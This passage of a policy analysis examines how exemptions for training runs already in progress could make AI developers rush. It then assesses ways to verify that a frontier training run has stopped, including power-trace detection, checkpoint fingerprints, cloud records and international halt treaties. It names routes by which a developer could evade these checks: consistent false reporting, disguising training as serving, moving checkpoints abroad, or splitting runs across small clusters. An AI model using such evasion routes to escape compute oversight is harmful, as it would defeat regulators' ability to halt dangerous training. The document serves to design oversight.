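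The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found that the data generally did not support the idea that buyers rushed. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected this method because cars respond differently to the economy and the oil price. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* that four studies differ on the size and timing of the effect. Some buyers probably did hurry, but no precise figure is reliable.

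Something similar happened in 2026, before another EPA standard due in 2027. CCJ's *EPA rules, sold-out build slots slow surging Class 8 truck orders* reports that truck orders in the first seven months were 120% higher than a year earlier. Buyers had other reasons, including ageing trucks and better freight rates. The rush ended in the summer when factories ran out of production slots, according to FleetOwner's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*. Uncertainty can have the opposite effect. *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that doubts about the rule had reduced demand in the preceding months.

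A rush does not always do lasting damage. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) found that early purchases before 2007 had little effect on emissions in 2022. The EPA's biggest mistake was expecting owners to scrap old trucks sooner than they did.

### Landowners and builders

The Endangered Species Act restricts logging where protected animals live. In North Carolina, a landowner whose old pines attracted a single colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers could lose $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. An owner could legally avoid the loss by cutting the trees before any birds arrived.

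In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) followed 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. They compared plots with many woodpeckers nearby to plots with few or none, allowing for the age, value and type of the trees. Owners with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during those years, compared with 50.9% for owners near many colonies. Those near many colonies also cut their trees about two and a half to three years younger.

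This study measures fear of a restriction that might arrive at any time, so it does not show how people behave before a fixed date. The same article gives a stronger example of that behavior. In 1999, North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally would in a year. That figure comes from a newspaper report and has no comparison group.

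Mapping land for protection can also set off a rush to develop it. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that landowners developed their land roughly a year earlier when it was likely to become protected habitat. When officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were looking for woodpecker habitat to protect, owners applied for permits to clear their lots, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

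Builders in New York City also hurried to get permits before a new construction code took effect on 1 July 2008. Largely as a result, American housing starts rose 9.1% that June. The Census Bureau calculated that they would have fallen 4% without apartment buildings in the Northeast. A local tax break for apartments became less generous at about the same time, so the code may not explain the whole surge.

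### Would AI developers do the same?

These cases show that people will move an investment forward to escape a rule, even when the saving is a small part of the total cost. Truck buyers reacted to a price increase of perhaps 3% to 10%. A truck bought seven months early is nearly as good as one bought on time, but an AI developer that starts early has to use older methods. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year, so a run that starts 60 days early would need about 20% more computing to reach the same result. The developer also needs a free cluster, much as the truck buyers needed a free production slot.

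The best public test so far was the EU cutoff of 2 August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) points out that OpenAI narrowly missed it, releasing GPT-5 on 7 August. Releasing the model a week earlier would have postponed OpenAI's duties for it under the AI Act by two years. Either OpenAI could not get the model ready in time or it did not think the postponement was worth much. The second explanation is plausible, because the EU could not fine developers for another year.

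Maynard finds in *EU AI Act training transparency* that developers without a published summary of their training data are mostly relying on the later deadline for older models. This shows that companies use the extra time when they have it, but not that any hurried to qualify for it. A developer that did would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

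### A choice worth $40 million

Suppose a new rule would cost the developer of the example run $100 million. The developer plans to start training 59 days after the rule takes effect, finish 100 days later and release the model after another 30 days of testing. It could start earlier with unfinished data, fewer trial runs and older methods. Assume that each day earlier it starts costs it $1 million, net of any benefit from an earlier release.

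| The law exempts models that developers had | Days early the run must start | Cost of the rush | Gain or loss from rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started training | 60 | $60 million | $40 million gain |
| Finished training | 160 | $160 million | $60 million loss |
| Released | 190 | $190 million | $90 million loss |

The developer has reason to rush only if the law protects runs that have already started and the developer is fairly sure the rule will take effect. If the chance is only 50%, the expected saving is $50 million, which is less than the cost of rushing, so the developer should wait. Rushing breaks even at a 60% chance.

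Some developers would still have a reason to rush if the cutoff were based on when training ends or the model is released. A developer that expects to finish training ten days after the cutoff could stop ten days early, or classify the last stage as an update. A developer that expects to release its model ten days after the cutoff could cut testing from 30 days to 20. Rushed testing may be the worst result for the public, since it weakens a safeguard just before people start using the model. A cutoff based on when training starts mainly harms preparation, including work to secure the cluster.

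The developer's calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If starting with weaker security raised the expected harm to outsiders by $50 million, the developer would still gain $40 million by rushing, but society would be worse off.

### Token starts and endless updates

A developer may not need to rush if the law does not carefully define when a run starts. It could train for one hour on the day before the cutoff, save a checkpoint and resume when it was ready. An hour on the example cluster costs $200,000, far less than the $100 million the rule would cost the developer. For $4 million, it could start 20 different runs and later continue whichever suited it.

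American tax rules have addressed a similar tactic. From 2013, wind developers could qualify for an expiring tax credit by spending 5% of a project's cost before the deadline, if they then made continuous progress. In 2025 the Treasury dropped the 5% test for most projects and required significant physical work instead. For the example run, a 5% test would raise the cost of a token start to $24 million, still well below $100 million.

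Requiring continuous progress would work better, because the developer could not leave the run idle for 59 days. But the rule could also take the exemption away from a developer that paused for safety reasons. The law would need to allow pauses after an incident or a bad test result, and the developer should have to report any such pause when it begins.

Even a release date can be disputed. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models that stay in-house. If so, a developer might later claim that it had been using a model internally before the cutoff. The regulator would then have to rely on the company's own records, so a law with a release cutoff should accept only releases that the developer reported at the time.

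The other way to stretch an exemption is to keep training a model that already has one. In the EU, an older model keeps its extra time to comply when its own provider updates it. Before the Commission published its guidelines, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued that every modified version of an exempt model should be exempt too, whoever modified it. The firm said that minor changes are hard to separate from substantial ones, and that a company modifying a model cannot properly document its changes if the original has no documentation.

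Those are good reasons to protect a small business that fine-tunes someone else's model, but much weaker reasons to protect a large developer that adds months of reinforcement learning to its own. A lawmaker could end the exemption once later training exceeded, say, 10% of the compute used by the cutoff date. If the example run had finished just before that date, the developer could train for about ten more days on the same cluster. The limit would have to apply to all updates combined, or a developer could avoid it by making a series of 9% updates.

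The experience with power plants suggests a further exception for safety training, which could have its own allowance. If any large update ended the exemption, a developer might put off useful safety training, much as some plant owners put off investment. The allowance would need a strict definition of safety training, because developers often train a model for safety and usefulness together. Security fixes would not need an allowance because they don't use training compute.

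### Do models age too fast for this to matter?

Models age much faster than coal plants. In a normal year, compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient, so a new model has about 15 times the effective compute of an exempt one that is a year older. Customers will usually want the new model, and the developer will have to follow the new rule to sell it.

An exemption can still delay the switch to a new model. Suppose a new model would cost $25 million a month to bring under the rule, and would at first earn $15 million a month more than the exempt one. If that advantage grows by $5 million a month, the developer keeps the old model for two more months. This delay is modest compared with that of a coal plant owner, who might have waited decades because a new plant was not much better at producing electricity.

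The short life of models is therefore a good reason not to fear another New Source Review, provided that developers cannot keep extending an exemption by updating the model. It offers less reassurance about dangerous models. A frontier model is probably most dangerous in its first months, before defenders have prepared for what it can do, and a six-month exemption would cover that whole period.

### Ways to remove the reward for rushing

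The simplest remedy is to set the cutoff at the date when lawmakers announce the rule, so that developers learn about the exemption too late to rush to qualify. The date has to be early because a proposal alone can start a rush, as it did when wetlands were drained in North Carolina. But proposals change and many never become law, so developers would have to plan runs around drafts, perhaps for no reason. The date when a law is signed is a fairer cutoff, but it leaves some room for a rush if word of the exemption gets out earlier.

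An expiry date reduces the value of the exemption instead. If the rule's $100 million cost is spread evenly over a year, a 90-day exemption saves only about $25 million, less than half the cost of rushing. An exemption would have to last about seven months to justify a 60-day rush. The EU's period for existing generative systems is well below that, at four months according to Techzine's *The EU AI Act gets serious on August 2*. An expiry date works less well if most of the cost comes during training, because the developer will have saved that money before the exemption expires.

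A conditional exemption covers only some duties. For example, a law could spare existing runs from new requirements on data and architecture but apply its security and testing rules to all runs. If the exempt duties made up $30 million of the $100 million, rushing would save the developer $30 million. American wildlife officials took a related approach in 1995 with the Safe Harbor programme, which promised landowners no further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of pre-emptive cutting in the 1990s. The programme may have helped, but officials had also drafted weaker habitat requirements in 1992, so owners had less to fear.

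In their research brief, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing in new standards or rewarding companies that comply early. If the cost were phased in over four stages of $25 million each, a 60-day rush would normally avoid only one stage. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that the EU's high-risk rules have two start dates. These would not limit the savings from a rush in the same way, because they cover different products and do not spread out the cost for any one of them.

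| Remedy | Saved by starting 60 days early | Gain or loss from rushing | Rushing pays if the rule costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $40 million gain | $60 million |
| Cutoff at announcement | Nothing | $60 million loss | Never, if the date is a surprise |
| Exemption expires after 90 days | $25 million | $35 million loss | $243 million |
| Exemption covers 30% of the cost | $30 million | $30 million loss | $200 million |
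| Four equal stages | $25 million | $35 million loss | $240 million |

A regulator could also charge for late compliance. The EPA has proposed letting manufacturers keep building older engines after 2026 if they pay a penalty. CCJ's *Pre-buy rush runs its course as Class 8 orders cool in August* puts the penalty at $6,000 to $7,000 per engine, compared with $8,000 to $12,000 extra for an engine that meets the new standard. Truck buyers who miss the deadline would therefore have a cheaper option than the new engine, so they have less reason to rush. A fee would suit AI duties such as record-keeping, but not security, because a developer should not be able to pay to leave a dangerous model poorly protected.

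For most AI rules, a short exemption with conditions looks better than no exemption or an open-ended one. It lets a developer finish a run without redoing months of work, while the most urgent protections still apply at once. The original law has to include the expiry date, because companies that benefit from an exemption will fight to keep it. In 1998, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to end the exemption for old power plants within ten years, but Congress did not pass it.

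## How could outsiders check that a run has stopped?

Outsiders can check fairly easily that a cluster is switched off, but it is much harder to check that a cluster still in use has stopped training. The most promising methods measure power use, but researchers have tested them only on a single chip and in simulations. A regulator may also need to know how much compute the run has used and when it began, since an exemption can depend on the start date.

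The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines such checking, or verification, as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions. The main kinds of evidence differ in what they prove:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Intrusiveness | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and cluster records | Who used how many chips, and when | What exactly the chips computed | Low | Yes |
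| Power readings | When a large load started or stopped | Which model was training | Low | Meters exist; tests for training are experimental |
| Signed training logs | That nobody changed the record after signing it | Whether the record was true | Moderate | The technology exists |
| Saved checkpoints, partly recomputed | That the stated data and code produced the weights | What other chips were doing | High | Experimental |
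| Reporting built into chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | Whether someone has tampered with the chip | Moderate | Not reliably |
| Resident inspectors | Whether chips are present and switched on | What a working chip is computing | High | Yes, given access |

Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. They give chip-based monitoring their lowest rating, which is for tools that don't even have a working prototype.

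### When did the run begin?

Preparation for a large run leaves dated records. According to the Joint Research Centre's external study, developers plan the infrastructure 3 to 12 months before a run starts, do scaling experiments 2 to 6 weeks before, and commit the computing resources in the last two weeks. A developer that says its run began on 1 March should therefore have results from scaling experiments in January or February. Missing records would not prove the date false, because a run that builds on an existing model may need less preparation.

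A power meter would give a clear, more independent record of when the example cluster started heavy work, but it would not show which model the cluster was training. To date a particular model, the developer could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's checkpoint, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing useful about the weights. If the developer later produces the checkpoint, the regulator can confirm that it existed on that day.

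Fingerprints for the whole example run would take a few kilobytes. They would also help expose runs started only to qualify for a badly written exemption, because a run left idle for 59 days would have no new checkpoints to report.

### How much compute has it used?

The Joint Research Centre's study suggests comparing the developer's estimate based on hardware with its estimate based on model size. A regulator could add a third, based on energy use. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a breach, but estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two.

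At full speed, the example cluster could have done 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP by day 45. A developer that reported only 10^25 would be claiming 2.6% utilisation, which is too low to believe. But an error of up to a factor of two either way around the true figure of 1.6 × 10^26 gives a range of 0.8 × 10^26 to 3.1 × 10^26, so outsiders could not tell from this comparison whether the run had passed 10^26.

The developer supplies most of these figures, so it could pass the test by lying consistently. Cloud providers can offer a separate check because they already record chip use for billing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips for months is probably training a large model. These records give only an upper limit on the size of a run and are less useful when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the study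 suggests that developers could voluntarily ask their providers to confirm the developers' reports to the EU.

Regulators could look for undeclared runs by requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must. They could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Employees may know more than any of these sources reveal, and EU law already protects those who report breaches of the AI Act.

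*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more direct system. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough information to prove how training had produced those weights. Governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. The proposal has shaped much of the later work, but according to the Joint Research Centre's study, the technology required is not yet available.

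An inspector could test a developer's records by repeating part of the training. If the developer of the example run saved a checkpoint every 33 minutes, the inspector could pick one, train from it with the recorded data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Each test would cost about $111,000 in computing. If the records for 10% of the intervals were false, 22 random tests would have a 90% chance of finding at least one false record, at a total cost of $2.4 million.

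The inspector would need a trusted cluster, and one with 1,000 chips would take about 56 hours to repeat a single interval. Chips do not always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, so the test has to allow small differences without accepting false records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the design of checks that can withstand deliberately misleading code and data as an unsolved problem.

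### A cluster that "only serves customers"

Suppose a regulator orders the developer of the example run to stop all training on day 45. The developer says it now uses its 100,000 chips only to answer customers' questions. An inspector can see that the chips are busy, but they would also be busy if training had continued.

During training, chips repeatedly alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Serving a model, which leaves its weights unchanged, usually lacks this pattern because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

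In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current it drew while idle and while serving a small model. A program trained on these recordings flagged anything different. It found all 188 periods of training hidden among the serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a regulator would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

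The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and occasionally run a known training job to confirm that the alarm still works.

One power meter for the whole building would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether such readings can reveal training. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Checking every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day. Over a whole day, the method detected at least 87% of the runs that were hardest to detect.

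The simulations assume that a training step takes roughly one or two seconds, whereas Meta reported steps of about 20 seconds on a cluster as large as the one in the example. The method detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it. It needs a trial in a real data centre before a regulator relies on it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving, because the chips do the same kind of work whether the model's output goes to a customer or to a grader. The only difference is that reinforcement learning later updates the model's weights. Kimpson's examples of ordinary training were two kinds of fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

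For this stage, the regulator could check whether the weights have changed by taking the model's fingerprint on day 45 and recomputing a random sample of customers' answers with that model. It could check where the output goes by comparing the amount of output with customers' bills. If the cluster serves the one-trillion-parameter model at 10% utilisation, it produces about 430 billion tokens a day. If customers paid for only 110 billion, the developer would have to explain what the chips were doing for the other three quarters of the time, though the explanation might be innocent, such as staff use or low demand at night.

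Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls such checks "inference-only verification" because they aim to show that chips only run permitted models. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would let some useful training continue. Lui considers inference-only checks useful but warns against relying on them for everything.

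The wording of the halt order therefore affects how easily anyone can check compliance. If the order covers all training on the cluster, any sign of training indicates a breach. If it covers only one run, a power meter cannot show whether the chips are training the banned model or a permitted one, so the regulator needs logs, checkpoints and people who can read them.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a simpler kind of order that would require companies to use all their computing power to run models rather than train them. Outside auditors with extensive access could enforce it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This could be a useful start, provided the auditors can see the clusters' records and report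 to someone other than the company.

If no check is good enough, the regulator can order the developer to switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this as a last resort because it also prevents the chips from doing useful work.

### Another country, or several sites

An idle cluster does not prove that the run has ended, because the developer may have continued it elsewhere. The full checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes and could be transferred over a 10-gigabit connection in about three hours. Barnett adds that a government may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy of a model, even if it has.

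Finding another cluster is harder. With 10,000 of the same chips, the remaining 55 days of training would take 550 days. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that sites with 100,000 chips are difficult to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. A regulator could therefore often learn that a suitable cluster exists abroad, but it would need the other country's help to find out what the cluster was doing.

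Developers also have ordinary reasons to divide a run among several sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that this spreads the demand for electricity. But each data centre handles only part of the run, so it is harder for a government to see the total compute. A rule should therefore count compute for each model and developer, and let regulators combine records from different providers.

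Governments would find it harder to check a run spread over many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins or looking for unusual internet traffic. Each measure would put more people under surveillance who are not training frontier models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Completing the rest of the example run in 55 days would take about 6,250 clusters of that size, which would be difficult to keep secret at present. Better training methods could steadily reduce the number of clusters needed.

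### How international proposals would treat a run in progress

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, with the United States and China leading enforcement. Further training of a model created before the agreement would count as post-training, which the draft caps at 10^23 FLOP. If the agreement took effect on day 45 of the example run, the saved model would presumably count as an existing model, and the cluster would reach the post-training cap in 42 minutes. Even if the rest of the run counted as new training, it could continue for only about seven hours.

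A country that discovered a run above the limits would have to report and stop it, and could resume it only with the approval of the agreement's technical body. Inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeated calculations would help countries check one another. If these methods were not good enough, countries would have to switch off chips.

The timetable is the weak point for a run in progress. Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The example run needs only 55 more days, so a country that broke the ban could finish it before the register was due. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative that would require the largest data centres to be declared within ten days. That would suit a halt much better, because the example cluster is just large enough to qualify and would have to be declared well before the run could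 finish.

*AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, would also begin with a declaration of computing infrastructure. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the world would then pause "all new model training runs", probably with inference-only checks. The word "new" could suggest that existing runs may finish, but inference-only checks would not allow them to continue. A treaty would have to specify whether existing runs must stop.

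Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" that includes compute limits built into chips. These limits would stop both existing and new runs unless their designers made an exception, but the hardware is not ready.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. Amodei considers the chances of a joint pause "very low" but thinks it is worth pursuing. Lifland and colleagues see more value in acting first, because American restraint would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy or steal. That would slow a rival more if it depends on American models than if it can advance alone.

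### Secrecy, cost and concentrated power

Companies and governments have good reason to worry that inspections would expose their secrets. Under the draft agreement, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices, but they could still remember what they saw.

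A regulator can reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets by using the least revealing check that can show whether training has stopped. A power meter reveals little about a model's design, and a checkpoint's fingerprint reveals almost nothing. Baker and colleagues also recommend analysing sensitive data in ways that keep it confidential, and limiting verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months. These measures protect trade secrets better in a halt of all training than in a dispute over one run, where somebody may have to examine the logs.

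The cost of these checks depends mostly on how much new equipment they need. Inspections and whistleblower programmes could begin soon, while network monitors and trusted clusters would take years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, argues that early investment can reduce the cost and the security concerns. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says pilot systems are already in progress, though Amodo builds verification hardware and would benefit from more spending on it. A few million dollars for checks seems affordable next to a $480 million run.

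The most serious objection is that the same system could give a few officials too much power. The draft agreement allows mechanisms for disabling chips remotely. It would also let countries use cyberattacks or military force as a last resort against prohibited development, so a false alarm could have terrible consequences. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could concentrate far more power in whoever built superintelligence first. Their reply gives a reason to consider a halt but doesn't show that a remote switch would be safe.

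Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Keeping the meters separate from the off switch would also help, because a mistaken reading would then lead to an inspection, not an automatic shutdown. But training could continue during the delay. The draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself, enough time for the example cluster to do 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times the limit for a new run.
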